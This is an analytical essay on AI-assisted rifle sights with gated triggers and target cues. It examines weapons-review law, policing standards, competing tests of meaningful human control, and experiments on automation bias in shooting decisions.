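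The testers should also choose participants who resemble the expected users. A company demonstrator who has practised for years may let go much faster than a signaller who fires a few times a year and hasn't slept. If the army plans to give the sight to medics and signallers, it needs results from them, and the reviewers may have to make approval conditional on a certain amount of training.

Software updates are harder to deal with because Article 36 doesn't mention them. Suppose an army reviews a sight that marks only drones, and an update later adds people. The rifle and the camera are the same, but the reviewer had considered mistakes such as marking a bird, and now has to consider marking a child. The army should review the updated sight as a new weapon. It should do the same if an update changes how the software chooses a target or when it releases the shot. An update that only corrects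 the battery display doesn't need a new review.

A review that covered only drones would be incomplete even before any update. Soldiers can lock on to things the software hasn't marked, so they could use the sight against people.

Human Rights Watch warns that tests only partly show how AI systems behave, and that performance can change over time and between environments. Data from one war may also be a poor guide to another. This suggests testing a rifle sight in the places where the army expects to use it, including streets with civilians in them. States rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the reviews considered these problems.

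### Policing, occupation and bases at home

Human rights law sets a stricter standard outside hostilities. Police officers, and soldiers doing police work, may use lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. Under the UN's 1990 principles on police use of firearms, officers should also identify themselves and give a warning, unless that would be dangerous or clearly pointless.

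Under this standard, membership of an armed group doesn't by itself justify shooting someone. A soldier in war may shoot an enemy combatant who is asleep or eating lunch, but a police officer who finds a wanted gunman eating lunch has to make an arrest if possible.

A police officer must therefore release a gated trigger in more situations during the held-shot interval than a soldier must. An enemy soldier who lowers a rifle without surrendering is still a lawful target in war. But if a man threatening a passer-by with a knife lowers it and steps back, the threat has probably ended, and the officer has to let go.

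Soldiers in occupied territory may have to follow both the law of war and the stricter human rights standard for policing, since human rights law continues to apply during armed conflict. A firefight with an armed group falls under the law of war, while a protest is normally a matter for policing. The Israeli army described its remote-controlled gun in Hebron as equipment for dispersing crowds, so the policing standard is the natural one. Residents of the Al Arub camp complained that the turrets there fired without warning, which is a more serious accusation under that standard than under the law of war. Israel disputes that its human rights treaties apply in the West Bank, but the International Court of Justice rejected this view in 2004.

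Another example is the US programme Domestic Shield, which will use SMASH sights against drones at bases at home, mostly in peacetime. Shooting at a drone isn't lethal force against a person, but a guard has to consider who might be hit when bullets that miss come down. If the guard then spots the drone's pilot outside the fence, the sight may be able to lock on to the pilot too. The guard can't treat the pilot as an enemy combatant, and may shoot only as a last resort to stop an imminent threat to someone's life.

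Smart Shooter's hostage advertisement mentions "criminals" before "terrorists", so the company seems to have police customers in mind as well. The law of war can allow a soldier to accept some risk to a hostage for the military value of killing an important enemy commander, but a police officer may accept that risk only to save lives, including the hostage's.

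## Is the person who pulls the trigger in meaningful control?

The person who pulls the trigger is usually in meaningful control. A soldier who picks a target in plain view and can stop the shot by letting go of the trigger passes the main tests, even though a computer times the shot. This is less certain when the software found the target, because a soldier who locks on to whatever the display marks may pull the trigger without having judged anything.

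### An informed decision by a trained user

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, derived a test from how armed forces already use weapons. They looked at soldiers entering a building, pilots attacking aircraft too distant to see, and ships launching missiles. They concluded that meaningful control has three components. The users make informed, conscious decisions about the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the users' training, give them effective control over it.

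One example of a lack of meaningful control is a person in a room who presses a button every time a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, the person fires it without knowing anything about the target or the consequences. A soldier who kills an enemy with a sword is at the other extreme.

A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers for information about the target. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot in control, because the pilot combines that information with knowledge of the missile and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful.

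A soldier easily meets this standard when they see a man aiming a rifle at the platoon, lock on with a SMASH sight and pull the trigger. The soldier has seen the threat directly, which the pilot could not do.

Meaningful control also requires the soldier to understand the weapon, which depends on training. The soldier should know how long the rifle may hold the shot, what the tracker does if somebody crosses in front of the target, and how often a released shot misses. Someone who has only heard the phrase "guaranteed hit" doesn't know these things. The same rifle could therefore be under meaningful control in a well-trained unit but not in a poorly trained one.

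The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, proposed a stricter test in 2014. It would require full awareness of the target area, enough time to think about the nature of the target, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody could ever recall a thrown rock.

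That is a good objection to a rule covering all weapons, but the gated rifle does fairly well on ICRAC's test. The soldier watches the target directly, although with a narrow field of view, and can stop the attack after pulling the trigger, which is impossible with an ordinary rifle. The hardest requirement to meet is time to think, which soldiers in a firefight often lack whatever weapon they carry.

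Horowitz and Scharre's test can hardly show that a widely accepted weapon lacks control, because they think a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that armies use today without controversy. If armies used target cues for twenty years without much complaint, soldiers' habit of trusting those cues would become part of the practice on which the standard is based.

CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank that published their paper, told states at the UN talks that these concepts help explain control over non-autonomous weapons. It took no position on whether states should make meaningful human control a rule. The test therefore suits a rifle well, but it sets a fairly low bar because it describes accepted practice.

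### Would the shot change if the facts changed?

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose a more demanding test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person can be "in the loop" and still lack control, because the person may have too little information, have too few options, or influence only the parts of the process that matter least morally.

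One proposed account of meaningful human control sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Both conditions build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Roughly, people control an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and that would respond to a good reason to act differently. They don't need to be free of every outside cause. On this view, giving a machine part of the work doesn't automatically remove human responsibility.

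One way to apply the tracking condition to a rifle is to imagine that a fact changes after the trigger pull and check whether the shot would change too.

| What changes during the held-shot interval | What could respond |
|---|---|
| The soldier's aim drifts off the target | The computer, by holding the shot |
| The target starts to run | The computer, by recalculating the lead |
| The target drops a weapon and raises both hands | Only the soldier, by letting go |
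| A child steps out beside the target | Probably only the soldier |
| The soldier recognises the target as a friend | Only the soldier |
| The sight has slipped out of line with the barrel | Neither, until a shot misses |

The computer responds to physical facts that affect whether the shot hits, while the soldier has to respond to nearly all the facts that affect whether the shot is right. The rifle alone would fail the tracking condition, but it never fires without the soldier, so it seems fair to apply the condition to the two as a single system, which can meet it.

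They pass only if the soldier notices the change and lets go in time, and the surrender case showed that even an attentive soldier will sometimes be too late. But an ordinary rifle responds less well to what the shooter wants, since many of its bullets miss the intended target. The gate therefore improves tracking in one respect, but it adds a period in which the soldier must keep paying attention.

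Identifying the soldier who pulled the trigger is easy, but it may not be enough for tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that a person who causes an outcome through an intentional act may still be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may not be in a position to understand what the system can really do.

Suppose an instructor wrongly tells a soldier that the sight identifies enemies, and the soldier shoots a farmer the sight has drawn a box around. The soldier caused the shot, but the misunderstanding behind it came at least partly from the instructor. Whether anyone can fairly be blamed is a separate question about accountability.

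### Three jobs that a human has to keep

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) use the reasons people give for wanting human control to derive three roles that a human must keep.

As a "fail-safe actor", the human prevents a malfunction from resulting in an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. This role comes from the law of war and from evidence that machines make mistakes a person would easily catch. For example, researchers have got image-recognition software to mistake a turtle for a rifle. As an "accountability attractor", the human makes it possible to hold someone criminally responsible if the attack breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes the decision to kill. That role comes from respect for the dignity of the people under attack,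 including enemy soldiers.

The gated rifle does best on moral agency, because a person decides that this particular man should be shot and the computer only times the shot. The rifle does reasonably well on accountability, because an identifiable shooter made a choice.

Acting as a fail-safe is harder for the soldier. A soldier who sees the tracker jump from one person to another can let go of the trigger, but cannot see a slipped zero or a bad wind estimate. Testing and maintenance have to guard against those faults, because the soldier can do little more than check the zero before a patrol.

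*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, an earlier report by Amoroso and Tamburrini, adapts a scheme by the roboticist Noel Sharkey to divide weapons into five levels of human control. The right-hand column applies these levels to examples of the weapons discussed here.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A soldier spots a fighter and locks on without a cue |
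| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | A soldier picks one of several boxes |
| L3 | Software selects the target and a person must approve it | A rifle locks on to the nearest person, and the soldier decides whether to fire |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | A self-aiming gun fires at drones under supervision |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | A weapon that hunts for targets after launch |

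They would require L1 or L2 for every weapon unless states agreed on an exception. They would consider L4 for purely defensive systems that shoot at objects, and regard L5 as incompatible with meaningful control.

Ordinary use of the SMASH sight falls within L1 or L2, so it passes. The boundary with L3 is less clear than it looks in the table. If the display shows a single box, the soldier has no alternatives to choose from and can only accept the box, ignore it or look for something else. A soldier who always accepts it is working at L3, even though the software is the same.

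In one mode of the British Brimstone missile, a person designates an area and the missile searches it for a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the person has chosen the area but not the thing the missile hits. An earlier version that worked only this way did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser. A rifle that chose its own next target would raise a similar objection, although its user could look at the target before firing.

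Amoroso and Tamburrini also think a weapon should be able to explain, in terms its user understands, why it suggests a target. In an earlier report, they treat weapons that can't do this as incompatible with meaningful control. A plain box on the display doesn't explain why the target was suggested, so on a strict reading the target cue fails this requirement.

This requirement seems too strict when the target is in plain view, because a soldier who can see a quadcopter doesn't need to know why the software marked it. The requirement makes more sense at night, when the software's box may surround a warm smudge in a line of trees. The report cites a useful distinction between devices that extend a person's senses and sensors that infer what is there. A rifle sight can do both, and a soldier who has only the inference knows much less than one who can see the target.

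### Computers have timed shots before

The most direct argument that the soldier is in control is that the computer doesn't start an engagement. The soldier chooses the target, consents to the shot and can withdraw that consent until the rifle fires. Armed forces have long accepted this arrangement in larger weapons.

Bombsights could release bombs automatically as early as the Second World War. In a common method today, the pilot marks a point on the ground, holds down the release button and steers towards the mark. The computer drops the bomb when it should hit that point, but if the pilot lets go first, the bomb normally stays on the aircraft. Holding down the button does much the same job as a soldier holding down the trigger.

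Several modern tanks have a comparable gate. The gunner's sight stays steady while the vehicle moves, and the heavy gun takes a moment to catch up. When the gunner presses the trigger, the gun fires only once the barrel lines up with the direction the computer has calculated, usually within a fraction of a second.

Guided missiles leave even more to the machine. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW talks, gives the examples of the Javelin and Hellfire, which home in on a target that a person has identified. The United States argues that this carries out a human decision more effectively and does not delegate it. Amoroso and Tamburrini want much stricter rules but largely agree about such missiles, placing munitions that lock on to a target chosen by a human at L1.

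These precedents make it hard to argue that the gated trigger by itself destroys meaningful control, because the same objection would probably apply to tank guns and guided bombs.

The comparison is weaker for long waits. A tank's delay is normally too short for much to change. A bomb run can last longer, but the aim point is often a building or a bridge, which can't surrender. Civilians can still arrive during the run, but the problem is worse with a rifle because the target is often a person whose legal status can change in a second.

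The precedents also have little bearing on the target cue, the box on the display that marks a possible target. In the traditional versions of these weapons, a person chooses the target and the computer only works out how to hit it. An army therefore can't defend the cue by citing decades of automatic bomb release.

A closer precedent for the cue is a pilot who bombs a target selected by headquarters. Horowitz and Scharre accept that people in such a chain may rely on one another's decisions, provided they don't trust blindly. But someone at headquarters has looked at the evidence about that target and is responsible for choosing it, while nobody has done this for an object the software has just marked. The engineers decided which kinds of shape should produce a box, perhaps years earlier, and knew nothing about the person now inside it. The soldier is the first human to assess that person,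 and so has more checking to do than the pilot.

### How much does a trigger pull prove?

The 2018 paper is also where the United States argued that an operator who approves a weapon's recommendations by reflex exercises hardly any judgment.

The paper's argument, though not about rifles, is one of the best reasons not to treat a trigger pull as proof of meaningful control. A soldier can aim, fire and remain free to let go of the trigger without ever asking whether the figure in the target box is a fighter.

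An army can't tell whether soldiers are exercising judgment by counting how often they agree with the software. If a sight marks 95 hostile drones and five birds, a careful soldier who recognises four of the birds accepts 96 of the marks, and a soldier who never checks accepts all 100. Their approval rates are close because the software is usually right. They differ only on the birds, so the army has to look at the cases where the software is wrong. Experiments on how people use automated advice do roughly this.

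The US paper also argues in the same paragraph that automating basic tasks may give the operator more time to understand the broader situation and judge it better. Taking control away from a person can also serve their intentions. For example, a US Air Force system takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, avoids the crash as any pilot would want, and returns control a few seconds later, once the danger has passed.

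The gated rifle gets only part of this benefit, because the soldier still has to steer the crosshairs onto a mark while watching the target. A rifle with a motorised barrel might free more of the soldier's attention, but it would also fire sooner, leaving less time to use that attention.

The United States also says that an attack on an authorised target can be unintended if the facts change significantly between the authorisation and the engagement, and gives a ceasefire as an example. The same reasoning seems to apply on a smaller scale when a fighter surrenders while the computer is holding the shot. If the rifle fires anyway, the soldier's earlier trigger pull is poor evidence that the soldier meant to shoot a surrendering man.

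The trigger pull alone doesn't show whether soldiers with SMASH sights usually fire by reflex. An army that wants to claim meaningful control therefore needs other evidence, such as what the soldier saw, how long they looked, and whether they had rejected wrong boxes in training.

### Decisions made before the soldier picks up the rifle

Focusing on the trigger may be a mistake. The Just Security article on embedded judgment describes a chain of judgments in which developers design a display that can overload users or bias their decisions, and commanders then limit where, for how long and against what kinds of target their troops may use the weapon. By the time the operator acts, fatigue, overload and machine speed can make any intervention "more symbolic than substantive".

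On this view, an army that wants more control over a rifle should put less effort into telling soldiers to be careful and more into the earlier decisions. It could turn off cues for people but leave them on for drones, limit how long the gate may hold a shot, or forbid the lock-on in a crowded street. These decisions affect every shot, including those fired by soldiers too tired to think clearly.

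Others in the debate put more weight on the last decision. Estonia and Finland, in a statement that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, called the final interaction between a human and a weapon before it delivers force "the most critical point". Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise control mainly by planning the attack. Planning works tolerably well for a known, fixed target but badly when targets appear unexpectedly and civilians move around, because the planners can't know what the situation will be when the weapon fires.

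For a rifle, the case for placing meaningful control in the final decision to fire is stronger. Neither the engineer nor the officer who chose the settings that morning can know whether a man at a window is holding a telephone or a weapon. Only the soldier can find out, so no one else in the chain can make that judgment.

Earlier judgments about design and training can easily spoil the soldier's decision. If the display hides the target's hands behind a thick box, or if soldiers are trained to lock on within a second, the soldier makes the last decision with little to base it on. Neither kind of judgment can replace the other, because the earlier ones determine whether the soldier can decide well, and the soldier still has to decide.

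Operators of the autonomous weapons in the article may be supervising a machine that acts faster than they can follow, so they plausibly have the least control of anyone. A soldier holding a rifle, by contrast, can prevent any shot by not pulling the trigger.

### The freedom not to shoot

That ability may be valuable even if the soldier never catches an error. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war at least as well as humans do, but they still see a reason to object. The law permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters but never obliges them to, so a machine that attacked every lawful target would remove the possibility of somebody deciding not to.

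Their main example comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who discusses George Orwell's account of fighting as a volunteer in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature and not a "Fascist".

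Many writers treat such stories as evidence that compassion makes war less cruel. Critics commonly reply that soldiers also feel anger and fear, which lead them to kill people they should spare. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this dispute by valuing the choice itself, whatever the motive. As long as a human decides, the soldier is not just following a script, and the person in the sights can still hope that the outcome isn't fixed.

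A gated rifle preserves this freedom. Nothing compels the soldier to lock on or pull the trigger, and the wait adds a few moments for second thoughts. Orwell also admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed a running man at a hundred yards. With a SMASH sight he would have had a much better chance of hitting, so he could no longer have told himself that the shot was pointless, but he could still have noticed the trousers and held fire.

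Shany and Shereshevsky extend the argument to AI that only advises people. They argue that users keep the formal ability to overrule the software even if they often defer to it, and that deferring is itself a choice. They therefore conclude that the objection to autonomous weapons doesn't apply to such tools. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't apply to a rifle with a target cue.

The argument persuasively distinguishes a rifle from an autonomous weapon, but meaningful control requires more than a formal ability to refuse. Someone who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up can also refuse, but has no information that could be a reason to do so. Orwell held fire because of something he saw. If he had seen only a box around a warm shape, he would have been just as free to hold fire but would have had no particular reason to.

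Shany and Shereshevsky wouldn't necessarily disagree. They limit their claim to human dignity and leave open whether people can properly check the software's output. Their argument is a good reason to keep a human at the trigger, but we need the other tests to decide whether that human is in meaningful control.

### When the rifle passes and when it fails

Whether the soldier is in meaningful control depends largely on whether they can see the target well enough, how much time they have, who or what selected the target, and whether they can still stop the shot.

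Seeing the target means seeing whatever makes it lawful to attack, such as a weapon, a uniform or a hostile act, and an outline is rarely enough. This condition matters more when the software has proposed the target, because the soldier may have noticed only the box the software drew around it. To find a target unaided, a soldier has to notice something about the target itself.

The ability to stop the shot matters more as the delay between the trigger pull and the shot gets longer. If the rifle fires within a tenth of a second, nobody could react in time to stop it, so the soldier has as much control as with an ordinary rifle. But if the delay lasts several seconds and releasing the trigger doesn't reliably prevent the shot, the soldier is committing to kill someone based on facts that may be out of date when the bullet leaves. That rifle should fail a test of meaningful control, however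 carefully the soldier chose the target.

| Situation | Meaningful control? |
|---|---|
| In daylight, a soldier sees a fighter aiming a weapon, locks on and keeps watching during the wait | Yes |
| The sight marks a drone, and the soldier recognises it as hostile before locking on | Yes |
| Under fire, a soldier locks on to a gunman whose muzzle flash is visible at a window | Yes, though with little time to check for civilians |
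| At night, the sight marks a warm figure and the soldier fires without checking what it is | No |
| The target runs behind a wall, the tracker picks up someone on the other side, and the soldier keeps holding the trigger | No, until the soldier has identified that person |
| The shot is held for several seconds, and letting go doesn't reliably stop it | No |

The soldier under fire passes Horowitz and Scharre's test because it allows for decisions made in fractions of a second. Requiring long deliberation would rule out self-defence with any rifle. Time pressure from the enemy is also easier to accept than time pressure from a drill that trains soldiers to lock on as fast as the boxes appear.

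A soldier who fires at a warm figure at night only because the sight has drawn a box around it is not in meaningful control, even if the figure later turns out to have been an enemy fighter. The result was lawful by luck, because the soldier would have fired in the same way at a farmer. An officer could test for control after any shot by asking the soldier why they judged the figure to be a target. If the soldier can cite only the box, they were not in meaningful control.

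## How do target cues and aiming help change a shooter's decisions?

*Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (Holland Michel, 2023) describes an imagined soldier on a rooftop who is covering the rest of the unit as it crosses open ground. Fresh laundry hangs from the balconies opposite. The gunsight draws a red box around a silhouette in a window, someone who seems to be getting ready to shoot. The soldier can't see the figure clearly, but the sight has been very good at spotting enemies, so the soldier puts the crosshairs on the box and prepares to fire. Holland Michel then asks the reader to suppose that the silhouette was a child.

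The opposite mistake is just as possible. Holland Michel points out that if the figure is a sniper, a moment's hesitation could seriously endanger the soldier's teammates. Telling soldiers to distrust the sight is therefore not safe either.

Experiments suggest that people rely on target cues most when they can't see well, and that they often follow worthless cues. They use cues more sensibly if they know how often the cues are wrong. There is much less evidence on whether aiming help changes shooters' judgment about whom to shoot.

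### How much should a box change the soldier's mind?

How much a shooter should trust the sight depends on how often it marks people who aren't fighters and on how many fighters there are. The table gives the chance that a boxed figure is a fighter, for two streets and three imaginary sights. Each sight puts a box around 90% of the fighters who appear at windows.

| Share of other people the sight also boxes | Street where 1 figure in 10 is a fighter | Street where 5 figures in 10 are fighters |
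|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% | 75% |
| 5% | 67% | 95% |

The first row is probably closest to the sights now in service, whose software detects people and movement but can't recognise hostile intent. On these sights, the box shows the soldier where to look, but the person inside it is no more likely to be a fighter than anyone else on the street.

The last row describes something like the sight in Holland Michel's scene. A unit that had fought for a week through a nearly deserted district would find a fighter in 95% of the boxes and would come to trust them. On an inhabited street, with laundry on the balconies, one in three of the same sight's boxes would be wrong, though the software would work as before and the display would look the same.

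Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Soldiers with this habit may do well in one place and badly a few streets away.

### Military police with live ammunition

The most direct evidence from a real rifle is more than twenty years old. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, put 12 US military police on a firing range with M16 rifles and live rounds. Silhouettes popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. In each run, ten silhouettes wore enemy camouflage and five wore friendly camouflage. The shooters wore goggles with clear or tinted lenses, and the darkest pair let through 2% of the light, roughly simulating dusk.

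A switch on the rifle simulated a friend-or-foe system in which a laser on the rifle queries a radio on a friendly soldier's helmet. When the shooter pressed the switch, a voice in a headset said "friend" or "unknown". Such a system returns "unknown" for an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a flat battery. In some runs the aid recognised all five friendly targets, and in others only three. The shooters knew which version they had.

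The shooters fired at 68% of the friendly targets when they wore the darkest goggles and had no aid. With the perfect aid, they fired at none in 180 chances across all three light levels. The imperfect aid worked about as well as the perfect one in good light, when the shooters relied mainly on their eyes. In poor light, they relied more on the aid and fired at friendly targets that it had failed to recognise.

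Kogler calls this misuse of automation and warns that an unreliable system could increase friendly fire. The results don't show such an increase. In the darkest goggles, shooters with the imperfect aid fired at significantly fewer friends than shooters with no aid. Someone who fired at every "unknown" would have shot at two of every five friends, while the unaided shooters averaged 3.4 in five. Holding fire would have been safer for the friends than either.

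The shooters took an average of 3.3 seconds to fire at an enemy with the aid and 3.4 seconds without it, even though querying the target took about 1.9 seconds. They evidently needed less time to decide when they had the aid. Kogler regards this as a gain in efficiency, which is fair when the aid is right, but shooters would also be expected to decide faster if they had stopped checking for themselves.

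In the dark, the military police treated "unknown" as if it meant "enemy", though it meant only that no friendly radio had answered. A soldier with a target cue could make a similar mistake, because the cue's box means only that the software has found something. The comparison has limits because Kogler's aid sorted targets the shooters had already found, whereas a cue finds targets for the shooter. The range also had no civilian targets, so the experiment can't show how often anyone would have shot a bystander.

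### What if shooters know how often the aid is wrong?

Statisticians have a standard rule for when to act on uncertain evidence. Applied to Kogler's range, the shooter should fire only if what they see fits an enemy better than a friend by at least this factor:

(friends ÷ enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, and there are five friends and ten enemies on the range, the factor is 5. An "unknown" from the imperfect aid rules out three of the five friends, so the factor falls to 2. An "unknown" from the perfect aid rules out all five, so the factor falls to zero and the shooter can fire without looking at the uniform.

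With the imperfect aid, the shooter therefore still needs to see some sign of an enemy before firing, and should hold fire when it is too dark to see anything. That conclusion depends on how many enemies are considered worth one friend. At three to one, the factor would be 0.6, and firing at every "unknown" would be the better policy. Kogler's shooters had instructions to fire on sight at all threats and to minimise friendly engagements, but these don't set a ratio.

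People need to know how reliable the aid is to apply the rule, and they are poor at judging this themselves. In an earlier laboratory study that Kogler describes, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) showed college students pictures of military terrain, some with a camouflaged soldier. An automated detector advised the students and was right 60%, 75% or 100% of the time. The students over-relied on it more often than they under-relied on it, even when it was very unreliable, and its reliability had little effect on how much they used it.

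Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an aid is. In a computer simulation, 24 participants used a rifle-mounted aid like Kogler's to help them decide whether to shoot at figures, and half of them were told its reliability. The researchers measured how readily each person fired when unsure. The participants who were told the aid's reliability came closer to the best policy for an aid of that quality.

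*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises the Canadian defence research programme behind that experiment. It reports that people's beliefs about the aid's reliability were related to how much they trusted it, and that their trust was related to how much they relied on it, but that their beliefs were only weakly related to their reliance. A soldier may therefore know how reliable the aid is and still follow it too often, because trust also depends on other things, such as how the device looks and responds.

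A later experiment in the same programme showed the aid's reliability on the display. In one version, a graphic dimmed as the aid became less reliable, and participants became better at telling enemies from friends. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability. A rifle sight might do this by drawing a faint or broken box when the software's identification is less reliable.

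The Canadian researchers then moved to a setup much closer to a modern sight. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes a room of screens in which soldiers look down a modified rifle and see yellow boxes around some of the figures. The researchers tell each soldier beforehand how reliable the boxes are, usually between 50% and 100%, and whether the system is more likely to detect one kind of person than another.

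Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told Motherboard that soldiers detected targets much better with the boxes than without. Soldiers who knew about the system's bias were also more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. Greg Jamieson, who works on the same project, concluded that the technology doesn't have to be perfect as long as soldiers understand its flaws.

That seems right for a simulator, where the researchers set the reliability and so know it exactly. An army would have to estimate it from tests, and the first table shows how misleading a single figure can be when the proportion of fighters changes. A soldier who learned on a training area that "nine boxes in ten are right" might be worse off on an inhabited street than a soldier who was given no figure.

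### Expecting an enemy

A cue might also work by making the soldier expect a fight. Bryant describes a model in which the soldier treats a stranger as hostile once accumulated evidence crosses a threshold. In Bryant's example, seeing a uniform and an AK-47 raises the level of evidence, and recognising the man as an Afghan policeman lowers it. Fear, fatigue and past experience can move the threshold.

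In one study, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a village in a modified video game. Before some blocks of trials, they read a warning of a general threat in the area. After the warning, they reported more figures as hostile but were not significantly better at recognising the real enemies. They also wrongly identified slightly more friends and neutral people as hostile, although this effect was marginal.

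This finding concerns a written warning, so it applies to a box on a rifle's display only by analogy. If a red box has a similar effect, a soldier could look carefully at the figure inside it and still be more inclined to see a weapon. Telling soldiers to look before they fire would not fully solve that problem.

### When a robot disagreed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, neither involving a rifle, on how a robot's advice affects simulated decisions to kill. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had contained enemies, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and then decided whether to launch a simulated missile. The researchers reminded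 them that mistakes would mean killing children.

The robot's opinions were random. It agreed half the time and disagreed half the time, whatever the right answer was.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
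| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. In the online version, one group received assessments only as text from a faceless machine. They still changed their identifications in 65.1% of disagreements, compared with 67.9% for the group with the most humanlike robot. This result is relevant to gunsights, which have no face or voice.

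People used some judgment of their own when deciding whether to defer to the robot. Those who changed their minds had been less sure at first, and they did so more often when their first answer was wrong. They were also less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to it would have been reasonable if that had been true, so much of the error came from overrating the machine.

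Participants were never told whether their earlier answers were right, so they could not learn how reliable the cues were. A soldier will notice if a sight keeps marking birds. But the lack of feedback is more realistic than it looks, because a soldier who shoots at a distant window may never learn who was there.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting and that future studies should use soldiers and police. Their participants also formed an opinion before they heard the robot's, whereas a rifle's target cue often appears before the soldier has noticed anyone. Because the soldier then has no earlier judgment to defend, a cue could be more influential than the robot was, but the experiment didn't test this.

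Knowing more about AI seems to help, but not steadily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course that mainly shows soldiers how well a new sight works could therefore make them more trusting of it.

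People can be much more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decision-making, participants received advice on ethical dilemmas from a robot or a human. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote, and nobody in the robot group mentioned following the advice blindly. These are self-reports, and few people would describe themselves as blind followers. Still, the contrast with the missile task is plausible. A box in a sight looks like a fact about the scene rather than advice about whether to kill, so it may not trigger the same suspicion.

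Kogler's shooters are the only people in these experiments who fired real bullets.

| Experiment | What people used | What the aid gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Kogler | Real rifle and ammunition | "Friend" or "unknown", on request |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Pictures on a screen | A judgment on whether a soldier was present |
| Wang and colleagues | Computer simulation of shooting | A friend-or-unknown signal |
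| Canadian boxes | Modified rifle, virtual targets | Boxes around some figures |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Pictures and a simulated missile | A robot's opinion, after their own |

The main finding, that people rely on an aid when their own view is poor, is fairly solid because it appeared with live ammunition as well as on screens. The high rates of deferring to random advice come only from an on-screen memory task. There seems to be no published experiment in which soldiers with a SMASH sight receive wrong cues, although one would need little more than the sight, a firing range and some dummies.

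### Red boxes and neutral words

Designers can try to reduce a cue's influence on the shooter. In a project called URSA, the US military research agency DARPA built software to help robots and drones scout for ambushes ahead of a platoon. According to Holland Michel, the software labels people only as "persons of interest", never as threats, because an ethics and legal group advised this. DARPA had also wanted the system to infer people's intentions, but dropped this when the group urged it to.

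By contrast, in online demonstration videos, Smart Shooter's sight and a rival from the Israeli firm Elbit display red boxes. The law professor Rebecca Crootof told Holland Michel that red dots would have a different subconscious effect from "little happy faces". Her guess is sensible, and an army could test it cheaply by changing the colour and comparing the number of wrong shots.

Neutral wording may not be enough. Although "unknown" is about as neutral as a label can be, the military police in Kogler's study still shot at targets labelled that way when they couldn't see. People judge a signal partly by what usually follows it. If most persons of interest turn out to be fighters, soldiers will soon take "person of interest" to mean "fighter".

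Another approach is to delay the advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see it, or showing it only when they ask. A similar measure reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. The SMASH sight already works a little like this, since the soldier holds down a button while the software searches. A soldier could scan the street first and then press the button, but this would lose much of the speed that armies buy the sight for.

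URSA's advisers thought that soldiers under fire could not use such delays. DARPA had first imagined the system as a device on a soldier's wrist, but the advisers recommended against this at their first meeting, and the developers gave the system to a dedicated operator well behind the fighting. The maker of a rifle sight doesn't have that option. An army could still limit when the boxes appear, for instance by turning them off for people in areas where civilians live.

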